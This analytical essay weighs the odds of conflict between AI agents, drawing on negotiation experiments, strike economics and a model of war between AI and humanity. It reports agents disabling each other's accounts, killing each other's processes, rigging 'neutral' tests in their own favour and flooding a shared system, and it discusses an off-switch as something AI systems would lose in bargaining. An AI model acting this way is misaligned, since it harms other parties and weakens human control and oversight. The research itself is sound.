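Agents fail much more often when they have to make their claims at the same time. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of agents bought materials from a common supply for their own private projects. They could exchange up to five messages each before submitting their purchases, and both got nothing if their combined requests exceeded the supply. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, and each could find the best joint plan when it worked alone with full information.

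Over 2,880 rounds, the agents asked for too much 15.7% of the time. The rate rose from 6.9% when their goals were fully compatible to 24.7% when their goals conflicted so much that the best joint plan earned only half of what the two could have earned separately. Talking helped a great deal, since pairs that couldn't exchange messages failed in 78% of these high-conflict rounds. But the messages weren't binding, and some failures came from agents losing track of what they had agreed to.

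Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the most aggressive behaviour. Three copies of one Claude model each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different language, and at first had no information about the others. Over four hours, they disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly killed each other's processes. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of the 120 runs ended by force or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce.

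| Study | Task | How often agents failed to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Agree on a price with a fixed program | 0.1% to 4.9% for twelve models, 47.8% for GPT-4o-mini |
| Liang and Xu | Agree on a supply contract with a copy of oneself | 1.6% when the buyer opened, 0.6% when the seller did |
| Yao and colleagues | Claim parts of a common supply | 6.9% with compatible goals, 24.7% with strongly conflicting ones |
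| Anthropic | Resolve contradictory orders | 2% of runs with Mythos 5 ended without a truce |

A run that ends in a truce can still include a damaging conflict. In some of the Mythos 5 runs, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and making peace. Counting such a run as an agreement is like counting a strike as a success because it ended in a contract, a standard under which almost no strike would fail.

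### Why a low failure rate says little about rare disputes

Suppose 10,000 negotiations pass without a disaster. If the true chance of disaster in each were x, the chance of such a record would be (1 − x)^10,000, which falls to 5% when x is about 0.03%. The record is therefore evidence that the risk is below about 0.03%, but only for disputes that resemble those 10,000. If they were low-stakes negotiations, such as the sale of a used bicycle, the estimate wouldn't apply to a confrontation between two governments' AI systems.

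Most negotiations between agents so far have been low-stakes, short and easy to repeat. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, 83.3% of the rounds that followed a failure produced a positive score, so agents could learn from a clash and do better. Agents that have irreversibly bound themselves to incompatible demands can't do this. The amounts of real money involved are also still small. According to *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), AI agents placed $20 million in orders through the payment company Stripe between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. That is 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments that Stripe processed over the same period a year earlier, and most of the agents' orders probably involved no bargaining.

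The breakdown rate for ordinary deals could underestimate or overestimate the rate for serious disputes. Easy disputes settle early, so those that come close to breakdown are harder than average. But people also prepare more carefully when failure would be ruinous, as the joint-cost theory of strikes assumes. Nobody has data on enough serious disputes between AI agents to show which effect is larger.

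Even a correct average failure rate would be a poor guide to expected losses, which also depend on how much is at stake in each negotiation. If agents conduct a million negotiations, each with $10 to gain, and miss 1.5% of the deals, they lose $150,000. A single dispute with $10 billion at stake and a 0.1% chance of total failure has an expected loss of $10 million. Reducing the failure rate in the small negotiations from 1.5% to 1% would save $50,000 and might not make the large dispute any less likely to fail.

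It is more useful to measure how the failure rate changes when an experimenter makes the situation more dangerous. Yao and colleagues found that conflicting goals raised the rate from 6.9% to 24.7%. Researchers could also vary how much agents lose if negotiations fail and how strong their commitments are. The results would show which changes make conflict more likely, but still wouldn't give the probability of a war.

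### Five premises for serious conflict

Since a base rate can't settle the question, people who worry about serious conflict rely on an argument. It has five premises:

1. AI agents will be able to bind themselves.
2. They will use this ability to press demands.
3. Some of these demands will be incompatible.
4. The disagreement outcome will be very costly.
5. No institution will step in.

If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the probability that all five are true would be 0.8^5, or about 33%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%. These inputs are arbitrary and only illustrate how much moderate disagreement about each premise changes the conclusion.

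A short program running on secure hardware can already bind itself to a commitment, but a large language model is much harder to bind. The best objection to expecting binding agents is that owners won't want commitments they can't revoke. A company that sees its agent about to lose a valuable contract will want to intervene, and a counterpart that expects this won't believe the commitment. A market in which companies pay for mandates they can't revoke would be strong evidence against this objection.

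**Pressing demands.** By Schelling's argument, any agent with a credible commitment has a reason to ask for more, and General Electric's bargaining shows that a company may do so. But the people in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment committed to only about half of the money. Agents could also use commitments to make peace. In several of Anthropic's runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a tournament that compared the speed of their programs, and the losers gave up their assignments. Even there, the agent working in the language Rust looked for tests that seemed neutral but would favour Rust.

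None of the experiments described here gave language models a truly binding way to commit. A simple test would have two agents divide 100 and give each the option of setting an irrevocable minimum for its own share. This premise would look much weaker if most chose a minimum near 50, and stronger if they chose 70 or 80, especially if they kept doing so after clashes.

**Incompatible demands.** Agents with conflicting goals do claim too much at the same time, as the experiment with shared supplies shows. They may also follow different standards of fairness. But agents that read each other's programs could adjust their demands before committing, and agents in a routine trade could learn from thousands of earlier deals. DiGiovanni replies that an agent may gain by refusing to look at what the other side has committed to. One could test this by measuring how often agents from different developers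 decline a free chance to see the other side's commitment. A rate near zero would be strong evidence against his reply.

**Costly disagreement.** Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, note that groups of AI agents already trade assets worth millions of dollars and recommend actions to commanders in battle, and they expect such systems to spread to energy, transport and other infrastructure. In most bargaining, though, the worst outcome is a lost sale. A terrible disagreement outcome makes any breakdown worse, but it may also make breakdown rarer, because it widens the range of deals both sides would accept. The estimate should rise if governments let agents act on weapons or power grids without human approval.

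Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that legal frameworks for AI models that trade on people's behalf don't yet exist. Governments have begun to study the problem. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists open problems even for agents governed by a single organisation. Most agents represent companies, and courts can still order companies to pay or to perform, but no court has much power to do this in disputes between governments. Early court rulings on contracts made by agents would help show how far existing law reaches, as would an arbitrator that rival governments agreed to obey.

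The premises aren't independent, so multiplying separate guesses at their probabilities is risky. If a court can order a company to reopen its agent's offer, the agent's commitment was never fully binding. A technology that prevents owners from undoing their agents' commitments would probably prevent judges from doing so too, so the first and last premises are likely to hold or fail together.

### Those who expect conflict and those who expect settlement

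Hammond and colleagues regard conflict as one of three main ways in which groups of AI agents can fail, along with miscoordination between agents with the same goal and collusion between agents that should compete. Hammond's co-authors include Caspar Oesterheld and Jesse Clifton, who also worked with DiGiovanni on conditional disclosure. Hammond and colleagues argue that making every agent faithful to its own principal doesn't prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge, so two obedient agents can still draw their principals into a ruinous dispute that neither principal wanted.

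They warn that agents that can't make credible promises miss out on deals, while agents that can commit may issue threats or lock in mistakes. Their suggested remedies include keeping humans involved and limiting agents' power to commit. They give no probability of a major conflict, but argue that developers still test AI systems mostly in isolation even though the systems will soon deal with each other.

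In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein makes a stronger claim, but about conflict between AI and humanity rather than between AI agents. He considers AI systems that can reason strategically, have goals that conflict with humanity's, and are roughly as powerful as humanity. He concludes that two causes of war in Fearon's model, disagreement about who would win and the inability to make lasting promises, are especially likely in this case.

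Suppose 100 is at stake and a war would destroy a fifth of it. If the AI systems think they have a 70% chance of winning and humanity thinks it has a 60% chance, the AI systems expect 56 from war and humanity expects 48. These add up to 104, so no division of the 100 satisfies both. With this level of destruction, a deal becomes impossible once the two estimates add up to more than 1/0.8, or 125%.

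Goldstein gives many reasons to expect such disagreement. Scores on multiple-choice tests don't translate into chances of victory, AI systems may behave unpredictably outside their training environment, and the two sides have never fought before. They may also analyse the same evidence differently. Some people may not consider bargaining, because they assume AI systems will always obey.

His second cause is a rapid change in power. Suppose there is 100 to divide this year and 100 next year, and a war now would destroy a fifth of both sums and give the rest to the winner. Humanity has a 90% chance of winning now, so it expects 0.9 × 160 = 144 from war. Next year its chance falls to 10%. The AI systems will then expect 0.9 × 80 = 72 from a war, so they will leave humanity at most 28. Even if they handed over everything this year, humanity would get only 128 from peace. It therefore attacks,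 although the war destroys 40.

If humanity's chance of winning fell only to 70%, war next year would still be worth 56 to it. With enough of this year's money, it could get more than 144 without fighting. Goldstein cites Fearon's later argument that bargaining can often prevent war when power shifts gradually, but he worries that AI capabilities may jump. Some compromises would also shift power. For example, an agreement to install an off-switch would weaken the AI systems in every later negotiation.

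A binding promise could prevent this war. If the AI systems could commit today to leaving humanity 50 next year, humanity could get up to 150 by keeping the peace. Better commitment devices would therefore make conflict from Goldstein's second cause less likely, since it depends on agents being unable to bind themselves. They would also make the conflict described by the five-premise argument more likely, because that argument depends on agents being able to do so. Evidence against the five premises wouldn't guarantee peace, since agents that can't bind themselves could still go to war.

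Goldstein's third concern is that a war would be hard to limit once it began. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if the other side is more than 50% likely to show it too. Human enemies have found limits that both sides recognised, such as coastlines, cities and the ban on nuclear weapons. AI systems may have no territory or civilians, so the two sides would have fewer such limits.

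Much of this applies less to conflict between two AI systems, because copies of one model would analyse evidence in nearly the same way, and even rival models learn from similar data. But one developer's system could suddenly overtake another's, so changes in power could be just as dangerous.

The case for expecting agents to settle starts from the same model. Goldstein acknowledges that most strategic conflicts don't end in violence and that more capable agents should be better at finding a compromise. DiGiovanni criticizes easy optimism but expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole, and the Center on Long-Term Risk expects them to adopt safe Pareto improvements by default. The rise in truces from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5 also supports this view.

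Anthropic interprets its own results more cautiously than the optimists do, concluding that cooperation doesn't follow automatically from intelligence or from aligning each agent separately. Its more capable models could also take forceful action faster, and Mythos-class models often locked the others out before making peace. The optimists are probably right about the typical dispute, where a temporary lockout does little harm and the agents can apologise. But when the first forceful act is irreversible, making peace afterwards doesn't undo the harm.

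### What to measure for each cause

The causes of strikes suggest what to watch in AI agents, but the strike record supports some of these predictors only weakly.

| Cause | What predicted strikes | Counterpart in AI agents | Effect of binding power on the risk | What one could measure now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | Higher joint costs went with fewer strikes in some studies only | Misread offers and forgotten agreements | Raises it, because agents can't undo a mistake | Failures in cases that each agent can solve alone |
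| Private information | Volatile share prices, in American data before 1982 | Facts that the principal hides or never recorded | Lowers it if agents disclose on condition of fair terms | Change in failures when agents can prove their limits |
| Ratification | Strikes were rarer where the law required strike votes | Deals that need a principal's approval | Lowers it with a broad mandate, raises it with two narrow ones | Share of agents' deals that principals reject |
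| Commitment to a demand | Case histories such as General Electric, but no large sample | Code or instructions that refuse less than a fixed share | Raises it, unless commitments adapt to each other | Demands and clashes when agents can bind themselves |
| Reputation | A strike during the previous contract | Public records and copies that share a reputation | Unclear, since a race to commit may replace contests of endurance | Change in concessions when later counterparts can see them |
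| Shifting power | No direct test | A rival about to gain much stronger capabilities | Lowers it if promises also bind the stronger successor | Size of capability jumps between negotiations |

Some of these measurements can already be made. In Project Swap, an agent that had chatted with its owner for five minutes ranked pairs of books in the same order as the owner 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about the people they represented, and that the agents traded well on the information they had. An agent that knows so little about its principal may often bring back deals that the principal would reject.

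The row on commitment is the least satisfactory. Commitment is the cause of breakdown that the ability to make binding commitments is most likely to worsen, yet the evidence from strikes is weakest for this row because unions and firms could rarely bind themselves completely.

### Where the comparison with strikes fails

Some knowledge about human bargaining carries over to AI agents. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents using prompts from competition participants, and found that principles from theories of human negotiation still mattered. But conflicts between AI agents differ from strikes in ways that affect any forecast.

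Strike data come from a selected group of disputes. The largest American samples cover unions with at least 1,000 members that already had a contract to renew. They leave out firms that closed, unions that collapsed and workers who never managed to organise. The remaining firms and unions had already reached at least one agreement with each other, so a strike rate of 10% among them may understate how often negotiations would break down between AI agents with no shared history, even if the agents bargained as people do.

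Unions and firms also bargain under laws that determine who may strike and when, and that forbid either side to destroy the other's property. Courts enforce the contract they reach. These rules help keep the loss from an average strike to about a twentieth of the surplus. Agents acting for rival governments might face no such limits, so strike losses are a poor guide to how much their conflicts would destroy, even if strike rates are a fair guide to how often those conflicts would occur.

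Most unions will negotiate with the same employer again in about three years, which gives both sides a reason to keep some goodwill but also a reason to fight for a reputation. Two AI agents that negotiate only once have neither reason, unless others can see the record. It isn't clear whether breakdown is more or less likely without these reasons.

Strikes are also slow. Boeing's lasted seven weeks, which gave the machinists time to run down their savings and reconsider, and the company time to find more money. Software can do a lot of damage before anyone intervenes. When Anthropic had agents share a system that could process only a limited number of jobs, they sent it requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

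Copying makes the largest difference to a forecast because copies of an agent tend to make the same choice, whereas strikes at different firms are run by different people and so are partly independent. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their work the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Similarity doesn't reliably help agents agree. In the high-conflict rounds run by Yao and colleagues, pairs of the same model claimed too much 30.5% of the time on average, compared with 19% for pairs of different models.

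Suppose AI agents negotiate 1,000 disputes a day, each with a 1% chance of breaking down. If the disputes are independent, about ten break down each day, and more than 25 almost never do. But if copies of one model handle them all, the conditions on any given day might have a 1% chance of triggering a flaw that makes every negotiation fail. All 1,000 would then break down on about one day in 100, and none on the other days. Both cases average ten breakdowns a day, but a forecaster who watched the copies for a month would most likely see none.
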